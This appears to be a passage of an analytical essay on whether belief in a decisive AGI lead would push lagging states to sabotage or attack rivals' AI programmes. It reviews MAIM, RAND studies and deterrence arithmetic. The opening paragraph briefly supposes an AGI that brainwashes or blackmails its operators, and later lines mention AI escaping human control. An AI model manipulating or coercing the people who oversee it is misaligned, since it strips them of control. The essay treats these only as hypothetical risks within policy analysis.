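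The people who run an isolated system may be its weakest point. Fearon imagines an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail them, and admits that he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over early-warning systems, but that AI which finds software flaws could confuse or delay these systems. A short delay could matter a great deal in an attack that lasts ten minutes.

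### Missile defence and other ways to deliver a bomb

Current American defences could stop very few missiles. Pimpale counts 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success, so they would stop about 24 warheads on average if each targeted a different one. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps block North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

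Pimpale thinks AI could change this by making military hardware much cheaper. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. Elsewhere, Pimpale's article forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at the two space companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, spending on materials, technicians and factory engineering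 would also have to drop by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing. The comparison also assumes that the lagging state gets no savings from its own, slightly older AI.

Decoys make defense less economical because they are often much cheaper than interceptors. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and crews can load targeting information before launch, leaving no later signal to intercept.

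Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other routes. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences. Fearon says an AGI would have to be remarkably capable to detect every smuggled device.

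He may well be right that the lagging state could always find some way to deliver a bomb. But if it hid nuclear weapons in its rival's cities and the rival found them, that could start the war the weapons were meant to prevent.

### From an invention to a fielded force

All these routes to dominance need hardware, which takes time to build. An AGI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, secure the materials, train the crews and decide how to use the swarm. Fearon stresses that each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and information. Better technical answers would not settle their disagreements. He suspects that the greatest military benefits will go to the state that makes its defence industry most efficient, which depends more on government and society than on AI.

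The delay matters because the leader has to stay ahead until its forces are ready. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to break out of mutual deterrence after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed at seven months, China would match the AI used to design the new American weapons long before those weapons were ready. But he expects the gap to widen as AI contributes more to its own development and companies guard their secrets better. This argument therefore also depends on how soon rivals could catch up.

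*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two more reasons to doubt that a lead would last long enough to be decisive: AI companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and a state afraid of being left behind might sabotage or bomb data centres. The second reason is not very reassuring, since it makes a decisive lead less likely only because a rival might attack.

War's unpredictability also limits what an AI lead can achieve. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Germany defeated France in 1940 through deception, but if French and British generals had moved troops to the Ardennes sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the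 German army. An AGI could have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

Weisiger expects any system that gives one side a large advantage to become the other side's main target. In Ukraine, both armies have countered drones with electronic jamming and simple netting. An AI-equipped army would lose equipment constantly, so its strength would depend on how fast its factories could replace the losses. Fearon adds that AGI would probably favour defenders, because attackers would have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. If so, a lagging state has less reason to fear what follows the shift in power.

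Finally, Weisiger argues that military victory often fails to produce the political result the winner wanted, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI would make occupation easy. It is less reassuring to a state that fears destruction, because an enemy that only wants to destroy a country does not need to govern it.

### Dominance without a disarming strike

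A leading state might not need to neutralize its rival's nuclear weapons if its economy could outgrow all others. Pat Fitch of Los Alamos National Laboratory told Pruet and colleagues that whoever quietly used AI to put fusion energy on the grid, or to develop a $500 electric car, "can own the economy of the world".

Winter-Levy answers that wealth gives surprisingly little control over a nuclear-armed state. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet they still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. This is good evidence that a poor nuclear state can survive, but much weaker evidence that a great power would accept such a position. Chinese leaders who want their country to be rich and influential might see North Korea's kind of security as a defeat.

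Superintelligence might also find a route that nobody can foresee. Fearon calls arguments of this type "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, nothing could protect against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if necessary. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do.

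That is a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't rule out the unforeseen routes. The extreme form of the belief also leads directly to preventive attack, because a leader who thinks AGI has no practical limits has no reason to trust submarines, decoys or paper codes.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy are more cautious about a very fast takeoff, which Lalwani says could really change their assessment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would notice new missile defences or millions of ocean sensors. They might not notice if the leader's AI suddenly became much better at analysing existing satellite images and intercepted signals.

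Sceptics' argument relies on the attacker being unable to test its strike, but the defender cannot fully test whether its forces would survive one, so the leader of a lagging state might doubt its deterrent. Fearon thinks that cyber operations could encourage peace if both sides were equally unsure whether the other had penetrated their systems. With a large gap in AI, the weaker side would do most of the worrying. It could respond by dispersing its launchers or letting junior commanders fire without orders from the capital, but Winter-Levy warns that such measures make accidents more likely. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also links greater reliance on AI in nuclear command systems to the risk of false alarms.

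### What this would mean for preventive attack

Fearon concludes that the fear of another state reaching AGI first does not justify intensive arms racing or attacks to prevent it. Weisiger similarly concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers agree with him about AGI's limits.

The sceptics' argument implies a higher value for d, the value of life under a dominant rival, in the earlier inequality. With s = 50 and w = 30, a war that stays non-nuclear leaves the lagging state worse off by 20 a year. If its leaders think their nuclear weapons would keep d as high as 40, permanent domination would leave it worse off by only 10 a year, so war is never worthwhile, even if they are certain of losing the race.

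Partly persuading leaders that a lead would not be decisive might not be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose they are 90 percent convinced, but see a 10 percent chance that the sceptics are wrong and that defeat would amount to national destruction (d = −500). Their average value for d falls to −14, and attacking becomes worthwhile if they think the rival's chance of gaining its lead is above about 0.33. If they expect the war to turn nuclear (w = −200), the same doubts do not justify attacking.

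Sabotage that ended the threat and left the attacker at w = 48 would be worthwhile above a probability of about 0.21, even for leaders who fully accepted the sceptics' case and set d at 40. The sceptics therefore have a much better argument against war than against covert attacks on a rival's AI programme.

Whether or not the argument is true, the lagging state's leaders will probably hold back if they believe it and may attack if they don't. The leading state would struggle to persuade them, because it would want its rivals to feel safe whether or not they were. The lagging state's own engineers and submarine commanders would be more convincing, and their government could act on their advice without trusting its rival, by buying more decoys or keeping more submarines at sea.

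## The case that a state expecting permanent defeat would attack

Suppose a lagging state's leaders expect a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage and don't trust it to leave them alone afterwards. If they value their state's survival above everything else, they may attack because they think their state won't survive if they wait. An attack might start a terrible war, but it might also stop the rival.

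### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A month later Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the assumptions behind such a race also predict that the loser would attack. They don't defend those assumptions, but accept them to see what else follows. Their argument about war can be set out in six steps:

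1. The first state to develop superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, including the power to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence would mean.
3. A rival's superintelligence project therefore threatens a state's survival.
4. A lagging state can see that its rival is getting close, and doesn't expect to win the race itself.
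5. A limited attack might stop the project without provoking all-out nuclear retaliation.
6. The lagging state therefore has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds.

Supporters of a race already accept the first two steps, since the first makes the prize worth racing for and the second gives them reason to expect a rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call the attack preemptive, though by the usual definitions it is preventive.

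They consider three reasons rivals might not attack a leading state. The rivals might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then they wouldn't be racing and the leader wouldn't need to race either. The leader might hide its progress, but it would have to conceal its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

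The third answer is the weakest, because a rival that didn't expect to win might still hold back if it expected to stay close enough behind that no lead became decisive. Delaney counts this among the main reasons to doubt that China would attack.

Katzke and Futerman also pose a dilemma about spying. If rivals can steal the leader's research, they can keep pace and the lead disappears, but if they can't, they may use force. Delaney points out that China has less computing power than the United States and might fall behind even with the same models. The United States could then lose its secrets and still face an attack, which would be worse than either outcome alone.

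Steps 1 and 4 are hard to satisfy together. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual rise. But if the jump is too sudden, rivals have no time to attack. The argument works best if the takeoff lasts months to a few years, so that a rival has time to notice it but a small lead can still become a large one.

Step 5 is the most doubtful. Katzke and Futerman reply that a cyber or conventional attack might look containable, since both sides would want to avoid nuclear war. They cite a war game in which the runners-up in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game don't risk their own cities, so this shows only that people in that position readily think of attacking. Rendall and colleagues cite a real case, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked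 nuclear war to stop a shift in power. But President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes, so the crisis is better evidence that governments will take serious risks than that they will attack first.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make much the same prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* but expect it to help keep the peace. They think states will disable any rival project that seems likely to produce a monopoly on superintelligence or to escape human control. The methods could range from covert interference with AI training to physical damage. A leading state that expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance has little reason to make one.

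They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that MAIM will become the default as governments recognise the stakes. They also want governments to make the situation safer by telling each other in advance how their responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

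MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, whereas under mutual assured destruction it threatens to retaliate if attacked. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

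Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two systems differ and prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, because losing the project is itself the penalty. The Iranian comparison has a serious weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

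### What China would have to believe

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China lags:

| Claim | His probability, given the claims above it |
|---|---|
| China expects the Communist Party to fall, or the country to stop being a great power, if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
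| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as proposed. The first two alone give a 42 percent chance that China attacks effectively, leaving about a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's rough judgements, but they imply that if China did attack effectively, there would be a 40 percent chance of a confrontation in which neither side gave way.

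The first claim holds only if Chinese leaders believe that an American lead would grow quickly and that their nuclear forces would not protect them from it. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American progress closely, but forecasting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. He also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might recognise the danger too late to act.

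The second claim holds only if China's leaders believe that they can't catch up, that they can do real damage, and that they could tolerate the American response. They would also have to distrust any American promise of restraint. Delaney thinks they would distrust it, partly because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as a challenge to its core interests.

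A state that is far behind may be likelier to attack than the closest competitor, because it could already think the race is lost while the United States and China still think it is close. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no prospect of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state like Russia might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

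### If the United States were behind

Most of this literature assumes that the United States leads, but the argument applies equally if it has fallen behind. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines how the United States and China might gain or lose influence as AGI emerges. Its author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, so he doesn't hold the winner-take-all belief in its simple form. He still considers what the United States might do if a surprise breakthrough put China ahead.

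According to press accounts, he thinks sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls military strikes the final option and says they would be "the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk".

TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as a recommendation, but Stokes describes it as the most dangerous choice on a list. The article also reports that he thinks the United States "should" try sabotage, but that word is not part of a direct quotation, and Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian account, describes sabotage as something Washington could try. Some of the quotations may not come from the report. Hotznplotzn, a forum commenter who opened the report, could not find the widely repeated line that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. Stokes also spoke at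 an online event and may have said it there.

The report is one analyst's work, not American policy. But Stokes has government experience in the country that now leads, and thinks its officials should study the use of force in case it falls behind. Dir.bg adds that Stokes does not work through how China would respond to the bombing of its data centres. This is a large gap, because the case for attacking depends heavily on that response.

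### How certain the attacker would have to be

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a government would have to be very confident that superintelligence meant domination before it took such risks. A simple calculation suggests that how confident it would have to be depends on how dangerous the attack would be. Let p be the chance that the rival will dominate if the lagging state does nothing, a the chance that an attack stops the rival for good, and e the chance that an attack leads to a war that destroys the lagging state. Katzke and Futerman assume that states consider being at an adversary's mercy as bad as extinction. On that assumption, leaders only have to compare the total chance of domination or destruction with and without an attack.

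If they wait, the chance of disaster is p. If they attack, it is e, plus the chance that they avoid a ruinous war but fail to stop the rival, which then dominates with probability p as before. Attacking reduces the total risk when

e < ap / (1 − (1 − a)p)

The table shows the highest risk of ruinous war that such leaders would accept.

| Chance of domination if they wait | Attack works 20% of the time | Attack works 50% of the time | Attack works 90% of the time |
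|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% | 89% |

Leaders could therefore choose to attack even if they were unsure of the rival's advantage and thought the attack would probably fail. If they saw a one-in-five chance of domination, they would accept almost a 5 percent risk of national destruction for an operation with a one-in-five chance of success. This result depends heavily on the assumption that domination is as bad as destruction. If leaders thought it half as bad, the 82 percent in the bottom row would fall to 29 percent.

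The calculation also assumes that the state must attack now or never. A government that is unsure can wait for better evidence if an attack would still work later. To attack now, its leaders have to believe both that domination is likely and that time is running out. AI differs most from a missile launch in this respect, because a rival can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

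A state needs much less confidence to attempt covert sabotage than to start an open war. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low, because that is their job. But sabotage still carries nuclear risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

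A crisis that began for other reasons would also make a state readier to attack. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Much of the risk of escalation would already exist by then, so the attack would add less to it.

### Whether an attack could work

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), made the main criticism of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubted both that rivals could carry out the threat and that it would restrain anyone. Mazarr later summarised their case as being that neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have reliable enough intelligence on the other's progress to justify starting a war.

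Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on a small number of huge data centres, which give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

Part of this disagreement is about what the attack has to achieve. Destroying a country's entire AI industry might require hundreds of strikes, while setting back one leading project might take far fewer. But the company running that project could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. A six-month delay would help the lagging state only if it could use that time to catch up, negotiate a deal or attack again.

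### Whether the threat would restrain the leader

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a credible threat of sabotage might still fail to deter, because a state that halts its programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged. If sabotage has a 60 percent chance of ending the programme, carrying on gives the leading state a 40 percent chance of success, while stopping gives it none. Carrying on is therefore better unless the attacker adds some further punishment. The leading state also has a reason to hurry, because it may be able to block an attack if it reaches superintelligence before one comes.

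Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can direct their threats at the most dangerous kinds of work, especially research in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. This reply is partly convincing, because a leader that gave up only that work could keep the rest of its AI industry and would lose much less by complying than by being attacked. The threat would work better if the lagging state accepted the same limit. Delaney thinks China might, since a government worried enough to attack would probably also agree to slow down.

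For deterrence to work, each side has to know what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Rehman and colleagues feared that if neither side could tell when the critical moment had come, each would grow more suspicious of the other, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

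Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think vague threats can deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But an attack on a power grid is a single event that everyone would recognise, whereas AI research progresses continuously and the company doing it may be unsure how far it has got.

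Some evidence already suggests that threats would encourage concealment. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy, which they call risky, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make their progress difficult for rivals to judge, and promise massive retaliation for any attack. A defiant response to Stokes's report in the state-run Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and did not suggest that China should slow its research. One commentary is weak evidence of what Beijing would do under a real threat, but it is the opposite of what MAIM's supporters would hope to see.

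The RAND critics now favour making AI harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States also disperse, conceal and defend its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja see heavy hardening as a step towards panic, because it would leave the lagging state unable to stop a bid for dominance.

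Both sides may be right about different stages. Once the leader's projects are well protected, an attack is unlikely to work, so a rival has less reason to try one. But protecting them could take years, and during that time a rival that expected permanent defeat would see its last chance to attack disappearing.

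## The case that even a convinced state would usually hold back

A state can have a strong reason to attack and still decide against it. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) start from much the same supposition as Katzke and Futerman, that AGI might radically change the balance of power. They ask what governments would do if that happened, and leave the technical forecast to others. They work through three scenarios for preventive war and judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

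### Four variables

Their framework has four variables. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them from the later version in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The table shows how each one affects the incentive to attack.

| Variable | Attack is more likely if | Attack is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | it is large, fast and lasting | it is small, slow or reversible |
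| How well preventive action would work | it would halt the state's decline | it would fail or only buy time |
| What preventive action would cost | the rival's response would be bearable | it could lead to a general war |
| How inevitable conflict with the rival seems | leaders expect the rival to attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

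Burdette and Demelash find the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's gains to last. These expectations are almost exactly the winner-take-all belief, so Burdette and Demelash agree with the previous section that it raises the risk. Clark points out that slow diffusion would lower the risk, because governments that are behind would feel they had time to catch up.

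These expectations all belong to the first variable, but a government also needs a reason to think force would help. Burdette and Demelash say leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believe four things at once: that the shift in power will be decisive and irrevocable, that it will leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent it, and that they can use force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway.

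Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a government holds the first of these beliefs, and a 50 percent chance that it holds each later one if it holds those before it. The chance that it holds all four is then only about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why war can be unlikely even when belief in AGI's power is nearly certain. The chance would be much higher if the beliefs tended to occur together, as they might in a government that already saw its rival as a mortal enemy.

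Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The most likely attacker would then be the leading state. There is good reason to expect this, because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a lagging state has to act on a forecast. The leader would also be attacking a weaker opponent, perhaps with AI that helps it find that opponent's nuclear weapons, one of the dangers that *Against racing to AGI* describes. A lagging state would have to attack a stronger opponent, with AI too weak to locate that opponent's nuclear forces.

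This finding is only partly reassuring for a lagging state. If its leaders expect a rival with AGI to attack their own AI programme, they have one more reason to fear being second.

### What restrains a state that believes

**Retaliation.** The fear of nuclear war restrains even a government that thinks domination by a rival would destroy its country, because an attack that led to a nuclear exchange would also destroy it. To attack, its leaders would have to believe that the fighting would stay limited, and the rival would have every reason to tell them in advance that it would not.

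Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. A data centre that trains a frontier model looks much like one that serves ordinary businesses. The attacker would have to explain to its public and its allies why it had risked nuclear war over such a building.

States have less reason to hold back from covert attacks. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND observes that a large military strike would be obvious, but a state might be able to hide its part in a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. The victim can't easily threaten to punish an attacker it might not be able to identify.

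An attack might only delay a rival's AI programme, because a state that loses a data centre still knows how to build another. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's programme, and say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. An attacker could therefore bear the losses of a war and still be dominated later.

The table shows how much this matters, using the illustrative values from the attack condition, in which a state loses 20 a year from war and 45 a year from permanent domination. It assumes that the damage from war is lasting and that the attack delays domination without making it less likely.

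| Leaders' belief that domination is coming | Delay needed to justify a non-nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 year |
| 90% | about 3 years |
| 70% | about 10 years |
| 50% | about 42 years |

If an attack would stop the rival for good, leaders who saw an even chance of being dominated would narrowly favour it. If it would only delay the rival, the delay would have to last four decades for them to favour it. Delaney counts an attack on American AI as effective if it causes a delay of at least six months, but a six-month delay would not justify war even for leaders who were certain of being dominated. A delay would be worth more if the lagging state could use it to catch up.

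Doubts about how long the delay would last do much less to discourage sabotage. If a covert operation leaves the attacker at 48 a year instead of 50, leaders who see an even chance of domination need a delay of only about one year to make it worthwhile.

A convinced government may still not know when to attack, because it may not know how close its rival is. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. If the lagging state attacks too early, it starts a war over a project that might have failed anyway, and the rival can rebuild with better protection. If it attacks too late, the rival may already have systems that can defeat the attack. Intelligence officers would have to tell their leaders that the right moment had come, based on evidence that experts in their own country might dispute.

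**Alternatives to attacking.** A lagging state can spend more on its own AI, recruit foreign researchers or steal the leader's models. Spying is especially attractive because it can both narrow the gap and reveal its size. A state can also restrict exports of something its rival needs, as the United States has done with advanced chips, though this only works if it controls part of the supply chain. These measures would harm the state far less than a war would, and they usually leave it the option of attacking later.

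Racing does little for a state with no prospect of competing, such as Russia, and a lagging state that starts to catch up may frighten the leader into attacking it.

A convinced state might also negotiate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the choices open to competing states. When the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, it can produce conditions for cooperation on limiting the spread of the technology. A state has more to gain from an agreement if it fears the technology as well as its rival.

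**Procedure.** Going to war normally requires many officials to agree, and some of them will doubt the forecast of a winner-take-all lead. But this restraint may fail when the belief is strong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended an American response to the development of an "AGI". Those who thought AGI gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. An aggressive response need not be an attack, and participants in an exercise don't bear the consequences. Still, the result suggests that people who hold this belief may try to bypass procedures that would otherwise restrain them.

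### How much the restraints would hold

Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers' complacency about superintelligence may reduce the risk of preventive war, even though it leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and without evidence or experience of it, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

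This is a reason to expect few governments to be convinced. It doesn't help predict what a convinced government would do, and it depends on the available evidence. A government that dismisses superintelligence today could change its mind quickly after a dramatic demonstration and have little time to think through the consequences.

Rendall and colleagues think the restraints might not hold. They think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

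The condition about evidence matters. In 1962 American spy planes had photographed the missile sites in Cuba, so President Kennedy's advisers argued about how to respond, not whether the missiles existed. AI research currently offers no evidence that clear. An unmistakable intelligence explosion would, and leaders could then no longer dismiss the danger or doubt that it was close. But fear of retaliation and doubt that an attack could work would still restrain them.

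The risk of war may therefore be low for years and then rise sharply. If so, a government's restraint early in the race is weak evidence of how it would behave near the end.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Such a war might not be counted as a preventive attack on an AI programme, even if fear of losing the race helped cause it.

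### Where the two positions disagree

Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues, Burdette and Demelash, and Rendall and colleagues all accept that belief in a winner-take-all lead makes attack more attractive. They disagree partly about how many governments would hold that belief, and how firmly. Katzke and Futerman assume that states understand the stakes, while Rendall and colleagues do not.

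The larger disagreement is over whether any attack could do lasting damage to the rival's programme without leading to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on the claim that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. If they are right, the second and third variables in the RAND framework both favour attack, and little would hold back a convinced government. But if sabotage would delay the rival by only a few months and bombing risks nuclear war, even a fully convinced government has no good option.

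Some of the apparent disagreement comes from treating war and sabotage as the same thing. Burdette and Demelash's estimate is about war, while Delaney's rough figures imply a 42 percent chance that China would attack American AI effectively, perhaps covertly. They could both be right if lagging states often tried sabotage but seldom went further. But sabotage can escalate, so frequent sabotage would make it harder to keep the probability of war low.

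Even a low probability of war can be a serious danger. If the chance of war between the United States and China over AGI were 3 percent, war would be unlikely, but few governments would knowingly accept that risk for a faster AI programme.

### Uncertainty can encourage attack or delay it

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") draws on the history of nuclear proliferation to examine preventive action. It argues that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially powerful, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

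Which effect is stronger depends on what the leaders are unsure about. They have reason to wait if they are unsure whether the threat is real, because better evidence may arrive, but if they don't know how much time is left, they have reason to act before that evidence comes, since it could come too late.

Suppose that a lagging state's leaders will learn within a year whether domination is coming, and that they can still attack then unless the rival has already broken through. War and domination are as bad as before. If the leaders now think domination is 50 percent likely, waiting is better unless they see at least an 88 percent chance that a real threat would become unstoppable during that year. If they think domination is 90 percent likely, a 14 percent chance is enough to make attacking now the better choice. A nearly convinced government can therefore have reason to attack over a risk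 of waiting that a more sceptical one would accept.

Uncertainty about the military balance adds to the danger. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win. Mueller stresses that leaders may start a war if they fear that a rival is about to become capable of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

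Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume that the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

Kreps's argument is strongest where transparency would show that the leading state is far from a breakthrough, because a frightened rival would then know it had time to wait. If transparency showed that a breakthrough was months away, the rival would lose its best reason to wait.

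## The case that the belief creates the danger it predicts

Governments have to base their decisions about AGI on what they expect from it, because nobody can yet observe what it does. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the real pace of progress and the real consequences of reaching AGI first than on what decision-makers believe about them.

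Mueller thinks a race to AGI would lead to war only if AI gave leaders a motive for using force and deterrence then failed. He sees no clear reason why deterrence would work less well in disputes over AI than in other disputes, unless leaders believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. The winner-take-all belief is one example.

A false belief can cause a war directly, as when a government attacks to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. It can also change how states behave until mistaken fears become accurate. A lagging state may fear that its rival is racing for dominance, will shut it out for good, and is preparing to attack. Governments can make all three fears come true by acting on the winner-take-all belief. But whether AGI would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage depends mostly on the technology.

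### Racing, secrecy and sabotage

Suppose American leaders come to think that the first state to reach AGI will dominate, and spend heavily to get there. Chinese leaders see the spending, conclude that the Americans want dominance and think they can have it, and spend more in turn. This creates the race that was forecast, but American officials take the Chinese spending as proof that China was racing all along.

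Spending is weaker evidence of a government's beliefs if companies would have spent the money anyway. Suppose Chinese analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that Washington holds the winner-take-all belief, and a 90 percent chance of a huge AI build-out if it does. If commercial demand made the build-out 60 percent likely even without the belief, seeing it should raise their estimate that Washington holds the belief to only about 39 percent. If the build-out were only 10 percent likely without the belief, their estimate should rise to about 79 percent. A government crash programme would therefore do much more to start this loop than a commercial boom.

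A government that expects the winner to take everything also has reason to hide its progress and to deny its rival chips and models. The rival can then see less and falls further behind. Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described the underlying problem as the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer can make others feel less safe, particularly when they can't tell defence from offence. Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because much of the progress is in datasets, private code and computing clusters, where outsiders can't easily see it. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian uses of AI look so alike that inspectors would need access to internal systems and code, which could expose military and commercial secrets.

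A leading state that denies technology to a rival does exclude it, even if the leading state only meant to protect itself. This loop could also help create a decisive advantage. Forethought concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only by working hard to stop its technology from spreading, and leaders who hold the winner-take-all belief are the most likely to make that effort. But withholding chips from a rival doesn't help the leading state find the rival's submarines.

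Secrecy can also make an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman point out that extreme security would probably concentrate a project in very few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

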